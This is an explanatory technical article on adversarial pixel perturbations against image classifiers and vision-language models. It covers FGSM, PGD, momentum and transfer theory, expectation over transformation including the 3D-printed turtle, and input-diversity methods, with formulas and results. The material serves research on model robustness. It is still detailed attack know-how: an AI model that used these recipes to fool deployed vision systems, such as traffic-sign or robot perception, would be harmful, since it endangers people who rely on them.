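# Transferable pixel attacks on vision models: expectation over transformation, robust proxies and reinforcement learning

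## Adversarial perturbations and why they carry over between models

An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberately computed change to an input that makes a machine-learning model give a wrong answer, or one that an attacker has chosen. In an image, the pixels are adjusted slightly, often too faintly for a person to notice. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) give the best-known example in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They took a photograph of a panda that the image classifier GoogLeNet labelled correctly, and shifted its pixel values by about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record. GoogLeNet then labelled the picture a gibbon with high confidence.

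Adversarial perturbations often work on models other than the one they were computed for, a property called transferability. This matters for security because an attacker can compute a perturbation on a freely available model, the proxy (also called a surrogate), and use it against a target model whose inner workings are secret. But transfer is unreliable. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) put the share of perturbations that transfer at anywhere from a few per cent to almost 100%, depending on the two models and the data.

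Much research since then has tried to raise that share. One approach, expectation over transformation (EOT), averages over random transformations of the image while computing the perturbation. Another computes the perturbation on a proxy model that is itself hard to fool. Some researchers also use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which pixels to change. All of this work starts from the same optimisation problem.

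### The optimisation problem

Write f for the model, x for the original image, y for its correct label and δ for the perturbation, which has one entry for every colour value of every pixel. A loss function L measures how badly the model's output fits the label. For classifiers it is usually the cross-entropy: minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to y. The attacker wants a high loss from a small change:

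maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The norm ‖δ‖∞ is the largest absolute entry of δ, so the constraint limits how far any single value can move. The limit ε is the perturbation budget. A budget of 8/255 lets each colour value rise or fall by at most 8 levels on the usual 0 to 255 scale.

An attack adjusts an image's pixels to raise the model's loss while keeping the weights fixed, whereas training adjusts the weights to lower the loss on fixed images. Both use backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients. The gradient with respect to the pixels, ∇ₓL, gives the rate at which the loss changes as each colour value increases.

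Goodfellow and colleagues used this gradient once. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every value by the full budget, in whichever direction raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y))

The sign function keeps the direction of each gradient component and discards its size. If the loss were linear in the pixel values, this would give the best possible perturbation, since the budget limits each value separately and the attacker gains nothing by leaving any of it unused. Linearity also suggests why such faint changes have a large effect. Suppose a model computes a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average size m. Moving every input by ε in the right direction shifts the sum by εmn. This shift grows with n even though the cap on each input stays the same, and a 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 inputs.

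Real networks are only roughly linear, so one large step can miss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(f(xₜ), y)))

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which clips any value more than ε from the original back to that limit. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. An older method, I-FGSM, repeats FGSM in small steps and differs from PGD mainly in starting at the image itself rather than at a random point near it (*Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, 2025).

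Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, added a running total of earlier gradients:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓL / ‖∇ₓL‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

Each step multiplies the total g by μ and adds the newest gradient, divided by the sum of the absolute values of its entries so that steps with large gradients do not dominate. Directions that recur build up in g, while those that keep reversing cancel out. Setting μ to zero gives I-FGSM. This momentum version, MI-FGSM, remains a common starting point for transfer attacks.

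All these rules describe untargeted attacks, which succeed if the model gives any wrong answer. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a label y* and lowers L(f(x + δ), y*), so the update subtracts the step instead of adding it.

Defenders use the same calculation. Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples so that it resists them. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a problem with two layers, where θ stands for the model's weights:

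minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over allowed δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

The inner layer is the attack, for which they used PGD, and the outer layer is ordinary training on the result. In an early experiment, Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with FGSM examples and cut its error rate on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the best network of Mądry and colleagues kept 46% accuracy under their strongest attack with full access to the network, and 64% against perturbations computed on other models. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) trained 36 networks adversarially and found that such networks make better proxies for attackers than ordinary ones.

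### What the attacker needs

A white-box attacker has the target's weights and can compute its gradients directly. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) define the white-box attacker in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* as also knowing the training data and the learning algorithm. Few real attackers know this much, so the setting is useful mainly for measuring how badly a model can fail.

Without that access the attack is black-box, and there are two main ways to carry it out. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on a proxy model, needing nothing from the target during that step. The attacker can download a proxy or train one with enough data. In one experiment, Demontis and colleagues trained their targets on 5,900 images of handwritten 8s and 9s and their proxies on 5,900 different ones, and never queried the targets.

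To run a query attack, an attacker must be allowed to submit images to the model and read its answers, which they use to improve the perturbation step by step. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, separate attacks that read the model's numerical scores from those that read only its final label, which gives less information. An attacker can also combine querying with transfer by collecting labels from the target and training a proxy to mimic it. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) notes that transfer improves as the proxy mimics the target more closely. Dong and colleagues objected that training such a proxy takes an impractical number of queries for large image collections.

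Reinforcement learning suits attacks that query the target model, because it needs no gradient from the target. The agent is the attacking program, which works in steps. The state is the information it has at each step, such as the current image and the target's last output. The action is the change it makes next, such as altering one patch by a set amount. The reward is a number that scores the outcome, perhaps the drop in the target's confidence in the correct label. The policy is the rule for choosing actions, usually a probability distribution π(action | state) computed by a neural network. Training adjusts the policy so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. Papers on such attacks often report how few queries they need, but a low count is not evidence that the final image would fool a second model.

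The target can be a vision-language model instead of a classifier. These models take images and text and answer in text, and many of them begin with an image encoder, a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is the standard example. It pairs an image encoder with a text encoder, and OpenAI trained the two together on 400 million captioned images so that a picture and its caption receive similar embeddings. CLIP's weights are public, which makes it a convenient proxy. The attacker replaces the classification loss with a measure of similarity between embeddings, and moves the perturbed image's embedding away from the original's or towards that of another picture or phrase.

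### Why perturbations transfer

The simplest explanation is that models trained on similar data for the same task learn similar functions. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* illustrates this with two logistic regressions, each trained to tell 3s from 7s on a different part of the same digit dataset. Their weights are nearly the same, so a perturbation aligned with one model's weights is also aligned with the other's.

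Goodfellow and colleagues thought that deep networks partly share this linear behaviour. To check, they computed adversarial examples on a deep network and tested two shallow models on them. When a shallow model and the deep network both erred, their wrong labels matched 84.6% of the time for a linear classifier and 54.3% of the time for a strongly non-linear model. This supports a shared linear component but leaves a good part of the mistakes unexplained. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) summarises a later account, in which different models learn the same fragile but predictive features of the data.

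Demontis and colleagues turned the idea into a formula. They assumed that the loss is roughly linear near the image and measured the budget as ordinary straight-line distance. The loss that a transferred perturbation adds on the target is then

Δ = ε · ‖∇ₓL_target‖ · cos(angle between the proxy's gradient and the target's)

The middle factor depends only on the target. A model whose loss changes steeply with its input pixels is easier to attack, whichever proxy is used. The cosine measures how well the proxy stands in for the target, and equals 1 when the two are the same model. Demontis and colleagues found that proxies of low complexity, such as strongly regularised ones, usually transfer better. The loss of a complex proxy has many peaks that would shift if the proxy were retrained on fresh data, so a perturbation that reaches one of these peaks may not raise the target's loss.

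The linear formula fits large networks less well. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, compared five classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and found that their gradients were almost at right angles to one another, so the formula would predict hardly any transfer. Yet untargeted perturbations computed on one network fooled another on 61% to 95% of the test images. Liu and colleagues point to the decision boundaries, the surfaces where a model's answer changes from one label to another, which did line up across networks. Their perturbations were also large, with a typical change of about 23 levels out of 255, more than a budget of 16/255 can produce. Much smaller perturbations fooled the network they were computed on but transferred poorly. The linear formula is best treated as a guide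 to small steps on smooth models.

Targeted attacks were much harder to transfer, because an untargeted perturbation only has to move the image out of the correct label's region, while a targeted one has to move it into a particular region on a model the attacker has never examined. Liu and colleagues found that with the methods of 2016, the chosen label almost never carried over. They got a large proportion of targeted examples to transfer only by computing each perturbation on several proxies at once.

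### Overfitting the proxy

A stronger attack on the proxy is often a weaker attack on the target, so shared structure does not fully explain transfer. Wang and colleagues computed perturbations for 1,000 images on one proxy, the convolutional network ResNet-50, with a budget of 16/255, and counted how often each model misclassified the perturbed images. They also tested VGG-16 and Inception-v3, which are convolutional networks too, and ViT, a vision transformer, which has a different design that splits the image into patches.

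| Attack success rate (%) | ResNet-50 (proxy) | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 49.2 | 54.6 | 32.8 | 11.9 |
| I-FGSM, ten steps | 99.6 | 36.5 | 17.7 | 7.5 |
| MI-FGSM, ten steps with momentum | 99.9 | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 |

Going from one step to ten doubles the success rate on the proxy and lowers it on every other model in the table. Dong and colleagues saw the same pattern in 2017 and wrote that one step "underfits" the proxy, while greedy iteration "overfits" it. A perturbation tuned to the quirks of one proxy does badly on new models, just as a model that memorises quirks of its training examples does badly on new examples. On this reading, momentum helps because it smooths out directions that matter only at a single step.

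Success rates from different papers are not always directly comparable. Wang and colleagues calculate theirs over all images. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) defines a fooling rate that includes only the images that fool the proxy. The two measures are nearly the same for I-FGSM but can differ considerably for FGSM, which fails to fool the proxy on half the images.

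Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, made the comparison with generalisation exact. A learner minimises the average loss over the training examples but cares about all the examples that might turn up. An attacker with N proxies maximises the average loss over those proxies, L_E, but cares about the average over all the models that might turn up, L_P. Models and data have swapped places. Yao and colleagues define the transferability error of a perturbed image x′ as its shortfall against x*, the best image the budget allows, and show that

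L_P(x*) − L_P(x′) ≤ 2 · (largest gap between L_P and L_E)

The usual remedies for overfitting therefore have counterparts in transfer attacks. The paper's bound on the error tightens with more proxies, with proxies that depend less on one another, and with simpler proxies when overfitting is the problem. Attacking a single proxy corresponds to training on a single example, which explains why such an attack overfits. In the paper's experiments, which used small networks and up to 18 proxies per attack, success rose with the number of proxies.

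The comparison has limits. Proxies are not independent draws from a pool of models, since people train them on much the same data, and Yao and colleagues needed special tools to get round this. Also, not every trick that helps models generalise helps perturbations transfer. A perturbation on a flat stretch of the loss, where small further changes make little difference, is not guaranteed to transfer better, though many researchers had assumed it would. *Transferability Bound Theory* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2023) splits the loss on the target into the loss on the proxy plus the change in moving from one to the other, and derives a bound on that change. The bound depends on flatness, but also on the inherent difference between the two models, which flattening cannot remove. The ViT column of the table shows how much that difference can matter. Even GRA, a far stronger gradient-based method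 in the same benchmark, reached 84.6% on VGG-16 but only 46.3% on ViT.

Using more proxies takes more computation, and an attacker may have only one good proxy. Gu and colleagues describe a less demanding alternative, which Lin and colleagues proposed in 2019. If a transformation of the image, such as scaling down its pixel values, barely changes the proxy's loss, then the proxy with that transformation applied to its input can count as another model. The attacker averages over several such versions to get something like an ensemble without training another model.

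## The 3D-printed turtle: how expectation over transformation works

The attacks in the previous section assume that the model receives exactly the pixel values the attacker computed. When the input comes from a camera, those values change with distance, angle and lighting. In 2017 some researchers thought this might make adversarial perturbations fairly harmless outside the laboratory.

In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) perturbed photographs of stop signs to fool YOLO, a network that locates objects in images. They then printed the results on A4 paper and photographed the sheets from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. They measured the destruction rate, which is the share of perturbations that failed after printing and photographing, out of those that had worked as image files. For an iterative version of FGSM, the rate rose from 32% at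 0.5 metres to 86% at 1.5 metres.

The test at 1.5 metres was fairly weak, since YOLO detected only 28% of the unperturbed signs from there. FGSM perturbations against a separate traffic-sign classifier worked better from farther away, with the destruction rate falling from 70% to 22%, probably because their pattern was coarser. Lu and colleagues concluded that a perturbation works best at a particular distance and loses effect at others. They asked whether anyone could construct one that works under most viewing conditions. If not, they thought, adversarial examples might be "a curiosity with little practical impact".

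Tiny changes to an image could undo an ordinary perturbation. Athalye (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Inputs*, perturbed a photograph of a tabby cat so that Inception-v3 labelled it a desktop computer. Enlarging the picture by a factor of 1.002 restored the correct label. Inception-v3 takes images 299 pixels wide, so a zoom about the centre moves the outermost pixels by about a third of a pixel. In labsix's *Fooling Neural Networks in the Physical World with 3D Adversarial Objects* (2017), a slight rotation restored the correct label for a cat image perturbed to be classified as guacamole.

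### Averaging over transformations

The remedy was to put the transformations inside the optimisation. Athalye and Sutskever (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, chose a distribution T of transformations, such as random zooms, and searched for a single image that would fool the classifier under all of them. With x′ for the perturbed image and y* for the attacker's chosen label, the problem is

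maximise E_{t∼T} [ log P(y* | t(x′)) ] over x′, subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

Here t is a transformation drawn from T, t(x′) is the transformed image, and P(y* | t(x′)) is the probability the classifier gives to y* for that image. E_{t∼T} means the average over transformations drawn from T. If T contains only the transformation that leaves the image unchanged, this is the ordinary targeted attack.

Because the attack maximises the average logarithm of the target's probability, it gains most by improving the views in which it is failing badly. Raising the probability from 0.01 to 0.5 in one view adds 3.9 to the logarithm, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.99 in another adds only 0.7. The average can still be good when the attack fails in a few views.

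Athalye and Sutskever tried three methods on the tabby cat, with "oil filter" as the target label and a budget of about 13/255. They changed only the pixels in a box around the cat. Ordinary PGD produced an image that worked only at its original size. They then ran PGD against five copies of the classifier, which enlarged the image by factors of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 respectively. The resulting image worked at those five sizes but failed in between. EOT drew zoom levels at random from the whole range between 1 and 5, and its image worked throughout that range.

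The five-copy attack fails because the perturbation overfits to a handful of transformations, just as Dong and colleagues saw perturbations overfit to proxies. EOT avoids this by drawing new transformations at every step, so there is no fixed set to overfit to.

### A four-pixel example

A small example uses an image of four pixels in a row and a classifier that computes the target label's score by multiplying the pixels by the weights (3, −2, 1, −2) and adding the results. The attacker may change each pixel's value by at most 1. The classifier receives the image unshifted half the time and shifted one pixel to the right the other half, with the last pixel wrapping round to the front.

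The plain attack uses only the unshifted image. The gradient of a linear score is its weights, so the sign perturbation is (1, −1, 1, −1), which raises the score by 3 + 2 + 1 + 2 = 8. The shift turns this perturbation into (−1, 1, −1, 1). Every entry now has the opposite sign to its weight, so the score falls by 8, and the average change over the shifted and unshifted images is zero.

EOT works out which weight each pixel meets in both cases, and averages:

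| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight without the shift | 3 | −2 | 1 | −2 |
| Weight after the shift | −2 | 1 | −2 | 3 |
| Average weight | ½ | −½ | −½ | ½ |
| Plain perturbation | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| EOT perturbation | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

The EOT perturbation uses the signs of the average weights. It raises the score by 3 + 2 − 1 − 2 = 2 without the shift and by −2 − 1 + 2 + 3 = 2 with it. This is a quarter of the gain the attacker could get by targeting one view alone, but it applies in both views.

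### From flat images to textures

By the end of October 2017, Athalye, Engstrom, Ilyas and Kwok had expanded the paper to cover solid objects. Their attacker controls a texture, the flat picture that a graphics program wraps around a three-dimensional shape, while the classifier sees an image of the finished object. A limit on how far each texture pixel can move would say little about how different the object looks. They therefore limited the expected distance between the views, with the same transformation applied to the perturbed and the original texture:

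E_{t∼T} [ d(t(x′), t(x)) ] < ε

They defined d as distance in LAB, a colour space with one coordinate for lightness and two for hue. LAB is designed so that pairs of colours the same distance apart look roughly equally different to people, which is not true of red, green and blue values.

Enforcing this limit exactly would mean projecting back onto an awkwardly shaped set after every step. Athalye and colleagues used a Lagrangian form instead, which subtracts a penalty for visible change from the objective:

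maximise E_{t∼T} [ log P(y* | t(x′)) − λ · ‖LAB(t(x′)) − LAB(t(x))‖₂ ]

λ sets how heavily visible change is penalised. Both terms are averages over the same transformations, so one set of samples can be used to estimate both. The only projection still needed is to clip each colour to its valid range. However, a penalty discourages large changes without ruling them out. Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that some of their examples look noticeably altered, though a person can still tell what the object is. Their results are therefore hard to compare with those of attacks held to a fixed budget such as 8/255.

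No one can compute the average exactly when T contains every rotation and lighting level. But the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so a sample will do:

∇ E_{t∼T} [ log P(y* | t(x′)) ] ≈ (1/n) · Σᵢ ∇ log P(y* | tᵢ(x′))

At each step, the attacker samples n transformations, applies each to the current texture, runs the classifier on the n results and backpropagates through both the classifier and the transformation to the texture. They then average the n gradients, add the gradient of the penalty and update the texture. The gradient estimate is right on average but noisy when n is small, and this noise becomes a serious problem in the attacks on commercial vision-language models covered later.

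Backpropagating through a transformation is easy for a rotation or a zoom. Three-dimensional graphics programs were mostly not built for it. Athalye and colleagues got round this by noticing that, once the object's pose, the camera and the lighting are fixed, rendering is a linear operation plus a constant:

t(x) = Mx + b

The vector x lists the colours in the texture. Each row of the matrix M gives the weights of those colours in one pixel of the rendered picture. If a pixel falls halfway between two texture points, its row has ½ in two places and zeros elsewhere. If a pixel shows the background, its row is all zeros and b supplies the colour. A graphics program already works out which part of the texture appears at each pixel, so the researchers modified one to output that information. They recomputed M and b for every new pose.

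The gradient with respect to the texture is then Mᵀ times the gradient with respect to the picture, where Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns swapped. In the four-pixel example, M is the shift, and multiplying by Mᵀ produces the second row of the table. A turtle needs many poses because any part of the shell that faces away from the camera has only zeros in its columns of M, so that view gives no information about how to colour it.

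### Standing in for the printer and the camera

A printed object goes through two processes that nobody can write down exactly. The printer gets the colours somewhat wrong, and then a camera records them in whatever light there is. EOT needs transformations that it can sample and differentiate, so Athalye and colleagues used a proxy distribution, a set of simple simulated effects meant to cover the real ones. (The word "proxy" here refers to a substitute for the physical world. The classifier was the real target.)

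"Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" used a different distribution of transformations for each of its three experiments and sampled each parameter uniformly from its range. Colour values run from 0 to 1.

| | Flat images | Simulated objects | Printed objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | scaled by 0.9 to 1.4 | camera distance 2.5 to 3.0 | camera distance 2.5 to 3.0 |
| Rotation | up to 22.5° either way | any | any |
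| Position | anywhere in the frame | shifted by up to 0.05 | shifted by up to 0.05 |
| Overall brightness | ±0.05 | fixed | ±0.15, and multiplied by 0.5 to 2.0 |
| Error in each colour channel | none | none | ±0.15, and multiplied by 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Random noise (standard deviation) | up to 0.1 | none | up to 0.1 |

The program also varied the background colour for both kinds of object. The printed objects needed the additional colour and lighting effects. Athalye and colleagues found large colour errors even in the best commercial 3D printing they could buy, and the errors differed from print to print, so a fixed correction table would not have helped. They made the channel ranges wide enough to include the errors rather than measuring them in detail. They expected that a more accurate printer, or a better model of this one, would have let them use a smaller perturbation.

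Researchers still build physical attacks this way. *Tex3D* (2026) makes textures that mislead vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. To make these textures, it randomises the object's pose, the viewpoint and the distance, along with brightness, contrast and blur.

### What the experiments measured

Athalye and colleagues reported "adversariality", the percentage of views in which the classifier's top answer is the attacker's chosen label. The measure is demanding because Inception-v3 chooses among 1,000 labels, and even a wrong answer counts as a failure unless it is the chosen one.

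"Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" tests the method on both flat images and simulated objects. For the flat images, it gives each of 1,000 photographs a random target label and tests each perturbed image under 1,000 new random transformations. On average, the classifier chose the target label under 96.4% of the transformations. For the simulated objects, it makes 200 textures, one for each of twenty target labels on ten 3D models, and renders each from 100 random viewpoints. On average, the classifier chose the target label in 83.4% of the renderings.

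Finally they printed two objects, a turtle meant to pass for a rifle and a baseball meant to pass for an espresso, and took 100 photographs of each:

| Inception-v3's answer (% of photographs) | Turtle | Baseball |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's chosen label | 82 | 59 |
| Another wrong label | 16 | 31 |
| Correct label | 2 | 10 |

Many of the "other wrong" answers were close to the target. After "rifle", the most common labels for the turtle were "revolver", "holster" and "assault rifle", and the classifier often called the baseball "coffee" or "bakery". The perturbation seems to have moved the objects towards a group of related labels. According to labsix, the classifier consistently labelled an unperturbed turtle "turtle".

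These results show that one fixed pattern can work from most directions, which was Lu and colleagues' question. They don't support labsix's announcement that the turtle was a rifle "at every viewpoint" and the baseball an espresso "at every angle", since the baseball failed to produce its target label in four out of ten photographs. The researchers took the photographs by walking around the objects and moving them up and down, not by random sampling, so the turtle's 82% success rate describes those 100 pictures and is not an estimate for any defined set of conditions. A colourful turtle on its own in the frame is also a much simpler scene than a stop sign seen from a moving car.

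### Wider distributions cost more

Athalye and colleagues report that a larger distribution of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation. An image that must remain adversarial under rotations of up to 30° needs less change than one that must also remain adversarial under shifts and rescaling, and a three-dimensional object generally needs more change than a flat image.

The four-pixel example shows why. With a budget of 1, the plain attack gains 8 in its single view, while EOT gains 2 in each of two views. EOT needs a budget of 4 to gain 8 in both. For any linear score, the best average gain is the budget ε times the sum of the absolute values of the averaged weights. Positive and negative weights can cancel when averaged, so this sum is never larger than the average of the sums for the separate views.

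If the image can now shift by 0, 1, 2 or 3 pixels with equal probability, every pixel is multiplied by every weight equally often. The weights 3, −2, 1 and −2 add up to zero, so no perturbation, however large, helps the attack on average. Athalye and colleagues mention a similar extreme, a transformation that replaces every pixel with a random value, against which no perturbation could work.

An attacker therefore has to choose the ranges carefully. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) models only effects whose ranges its researchers could justify, because overly complex transformations made it hard for the optimisation to converge. In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) tested how the width of the ranges affects adversarial patches, which are printed patterns that cover part of an object. For each patch, they reconstructed a real scene as a 3D model from photographs,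 fixed the patch to an object in it and rendered the scene from many viewpoints. Patches made without EOT worked almost only near the view they were designed for. Narrow ranges helped a little and wide ranges helped a lot, but widening them further brought no consistent gain. *AdvDyn* (2026), which studies patches for infrared cameras, drops fixed ranges and adjusts the strength of the simulated effects to the complexity of the scene and the size of the target.

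### Transformations outside the sampled set

EOT offers no guarantee for views that the distribution leaves out. In the four-pixel example, the EOT perturbation gains 2 with no shift or a shift of one pixel, but loses 2 with a shift of two or three pixels. The optimisation did not penalise this loss because the distribution did not include those larger shifts.

A universal perturbation is a single pattern that fools a model when added to almost any image. It could be used as a sticker on a camera lens, for example. Athalye and colleagues found in preliminary tests that such patterns do not survive transformation by default, and *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Xu and Singh, 2022) found the same weakness in larger experiments. Xu and Singh averaged over both images and transformations, and counted a pattern as surviving a transformation if it still fooled Inception-v3 on more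 than 60% of test images. Under random rotations of up to 20°, a standard universal perturbation survived none of the rotations. Combining universal perturbations directly with EOT raised this to 69.9%, and Xu and Singh's own method, which keeps refining the pattern until its estimated robustness passes a threshold, raised it to 93.2%.

They then tested each pattern on transformations not used in its training. A pattern trained only on simulated fog survived 95.2% of fog transformations, but only 3.9% of JPEG compressions and 0.1% of a mixed set of small rotations, shifts and similar changes. Another pattern, trained on random mixtures of spatial, colour and frequency changes, survived 78.8% of the fog transformations and 73.3% of the JPEG compressions, and at least 58.3% of the transformations in each of the 17 test sets. Varied training made a pattern robust to more kinds of transformation,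 but somewhat less robust than a specialised pattern under the conditions that pattern was trained for.

Training a patch on varied transformations helps little if they are the wrong kind. Yuan and Zhang compared patches trained only on geometric changes, such as rotation, scaling and perspective, with patches trained only on blur, noise and compression. The geometric patches gave most of the benefit of full EOT. The others had almost no effect in most views, because a moving camera mainly changes the geometry.

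Even geometric transformations can be unrealistic if they treat an object as a flat picture. Yuan and Zhang attached printed patches to seven real objects and compared the photographs with images made the usual way, by warping the patch and pasting it in. For views from within a metre at angles of 45° or more, the simulated patches succeeded 59.85% of the time, but the real ones only 0.19%. A patch on a surface shrinks and distorts when seen from the side, as *Beyond the Patch* (2026) also points out, while a textured solid object keeps a more stable apparent size. The turtle had this advantage, and its designers rendered it in three dimensions from the start.

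More samples from the same distribution only partly solve the problem. Estimating an average is cheap. Xu and Singh use a standard bound, by which

n ≥ ln(2/φ) / (2ψ²)

random transformations are enough to estimate a perturbation's survival rate to within ψ, with a probability of at least 1 − φ. For an error of five percentage points and 95% confidence, that comes to 738 samples, however complicated the transformations. Finding the most damaging disturbance is much harder. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Attacks Against Unknown Disturbances via Inverse Gradient Sample*, consider disturbances that can change every pixel value independently. The distance from the worst one to the nearest of n random samples shrinks only as n^(−1/m), where m is the number of pixel values. Halving it takes 2ᵐ times as many samples, and m is 196,608 for a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels.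 This exaggerates the difficulty for rotations and zooms, which have one parameter each, but it does explain how a perturbation with a good average can still have weak spots.

Zhang and colleagues' own attack, IGSA, draws random disturbances as EOT does, but moves each one a step in the direction that most harms the attack before updating the perturbation to withstand it. The researchers made targeted perturbations with a budget of 16/255 and disturbed the finished images in four ways, one of which combined resizing, a 5° rotation and a change of perspective.

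| Attack success rate (%) | Blur | JPEG | 10° rotation | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, PGD | 0.3 | 31.3 | 4.2 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-34, PGD with EOT | 91.7 | 100.0 | 40.3 | 22.9 |
| ResNet-34, IGSA | 97.2 | 100.0 | 75.0 | 50.8 |
| ViT, PGD | 9.3 | 17.2 | 6.1 | 0.0 |
| ViT, PGD with EOT | 87.6 | 89.2 | 70.9 | 26.7 |
| ViT, IGSA | 92.2 | 91.9 | 85.3 | 27.0 |

Most of these attacks succeeded nearly every time on undisturbed images, so plain PGD is as fragile in 2026 as it was in 2017. EOT recovers most of the loss under blur and compression, but much less under the combined disturbance. IGSA improves considerably on EOT for ResNet-34, but hardly at all for the combined disturbance on ViT. In another test, with a stronger change of perspective, EOT did better than IGSA on both networks, with 43.6% against 21.6% on ViT. Searching for the worst disturbance near an image seems useful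 in addition to choosing the right transformations, but not as a replacement for it.

### Many views of one classifier

Athalye and colleagues used a white-box attack throughout, computing every perturbation with the gradients of Inception-v3 and testing every result on the same model. The turtle's 82% measures how well the pattern carries over between views of the turtle for that one classifier, including real photographs that differ from the simulated views used in the optimisation. The experiment did not test transferability between models, so it leaves open whether another network would have classified the turtle as a rifle.

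The two properties are easy to confuse because "transfer to the physical world" was already a common phrase in 2017. *Towards Transferable Targeted 3D Adversarial Attack in the Physical World* (Huang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) still described targeted 3D attacks that transfer between models as unexplored.

Xu and Singh tested robustness to transformations and transfer between models together, in the easier untargeted case. Their universal perturbation for Inception-v3 survived 86.4% of a mixed set of transformations on that network, 65.2% on MobileNet, another convolutional network, and 35.1% on a vision transformer. Its robustness carried over to other models, but much of it was lost when the architecture changed. Random transformations can also increase transferability, but an attacker using them for that purpose may want quite different ones from those that imitate a camera.

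## Learning which transformations help an attack transfer

An attacker who sends an image file to an unknown classifier doesn't need to simulate the effects of a camera, so they can choose transformations purely for how much they reduce overfitting to the proxy. Researchers first used fixed combinations of transformations and later wrote programs to search for good ones.

### Three fixed recipes

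Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, changed one thing about I-FGSM. Before each gradient calculation, their attack either leaves the image alone or, half the time, resizes it from 299 pixels across to a random size below 330 and pads it with zeros to 330, at a random position. If T is this random operation, drawn afresh at every step, the update is

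xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(f(T(xₜ)), y)))

I-FGSM perturbations computed on Inception-v3 with a budget of 15/255 fooled Inception-v4 on 14.8% of images. Adding input diversity raised this to 35.5%, adding momentum instead raised it to 36.6%, and adding both raised it to 63.9%. Networks trained on adversarial examples were much harder to fool, and perturbations from the same proxy succeeded on at most 14.3% of images.

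Xie and colleagues wrote that input diversity differs from EOT because it targets black-box models, aims to reduce overfitting and takes no average within a step. The last difference is smaller than it sounds, because EOT only estimates its average from a sample of transformations. Input diversity is therefore EOT with one sample per step, drawn from a distribution that leaves the image unaltered half the time.

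The sign function complicates this. Suppose a pixel's gradient is 3 in a third of the views and −1 in the rest. The average gradient is +⅓, so EOT would raise the pixel. But the signs of the gradients average −⅓, so an attack that steps by the sign of one view at a time would tend to lower it. Momentum mostly fixes this, because it adds up the gradients with their relative sizes before taking the sign.

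*Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks* (Lin, Song and colleagues, 2019) averaged the gradients of five copies of the image, with pixel values multiplied by 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ and 1/16. This is EOT over five equally likely brightness levels, computing the full average at every step instead of sampling. The gaps between these levels do no harm, unlike those between the tabby cat's five zoom levels, because the target receives only the full-brightness image.

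Each copy can substitute for another model only if scaling barely changes the proxy's loss. The loss must still change a little, because if it were identical for every scaled image, the gradients would be too, and averaging them would achieve nothing. Lin and colleagues measured the losses of four networks at scales from 0.1 to 2.0 and found them steady up to 1.3. Their darkest copy, at a scale of 0.0625, is below the range they tested.

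Wang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Admix*, added a faint second picture to the scaled copies. With z for a random image from another category, each view is

γ · (x + 0.2 · z), with γ = 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ or 1/16

and the loss still uses the correct label of x. Three random pictures and five brightness levels make fifteen gradients per step. This too fits the EOT formula, with the average sampled over z and computed in full over γ. It has little in common with EOT's original purpose, since no camera blends a turtle with a random photograph.

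All three recipes did better than momentum alone in the *Admix* experiments. When attacks were transferred from Inception-v3 to Inception-v4, input diversity succeeded on 64.3% of images, scaled copies on 69.4% and Admix on 82.6%. But these attacks compute one, five and fifteen gradients per step, respectively, so the ranking could reflect the amount of computation. A control experiment suggests that the choice of views also matters. When Wang, He and colleagues replaced Admix's blending with Cutmix, which pastes a patch of the second image over the first, and kept the rest of the procedure, the attack transferred much less well.

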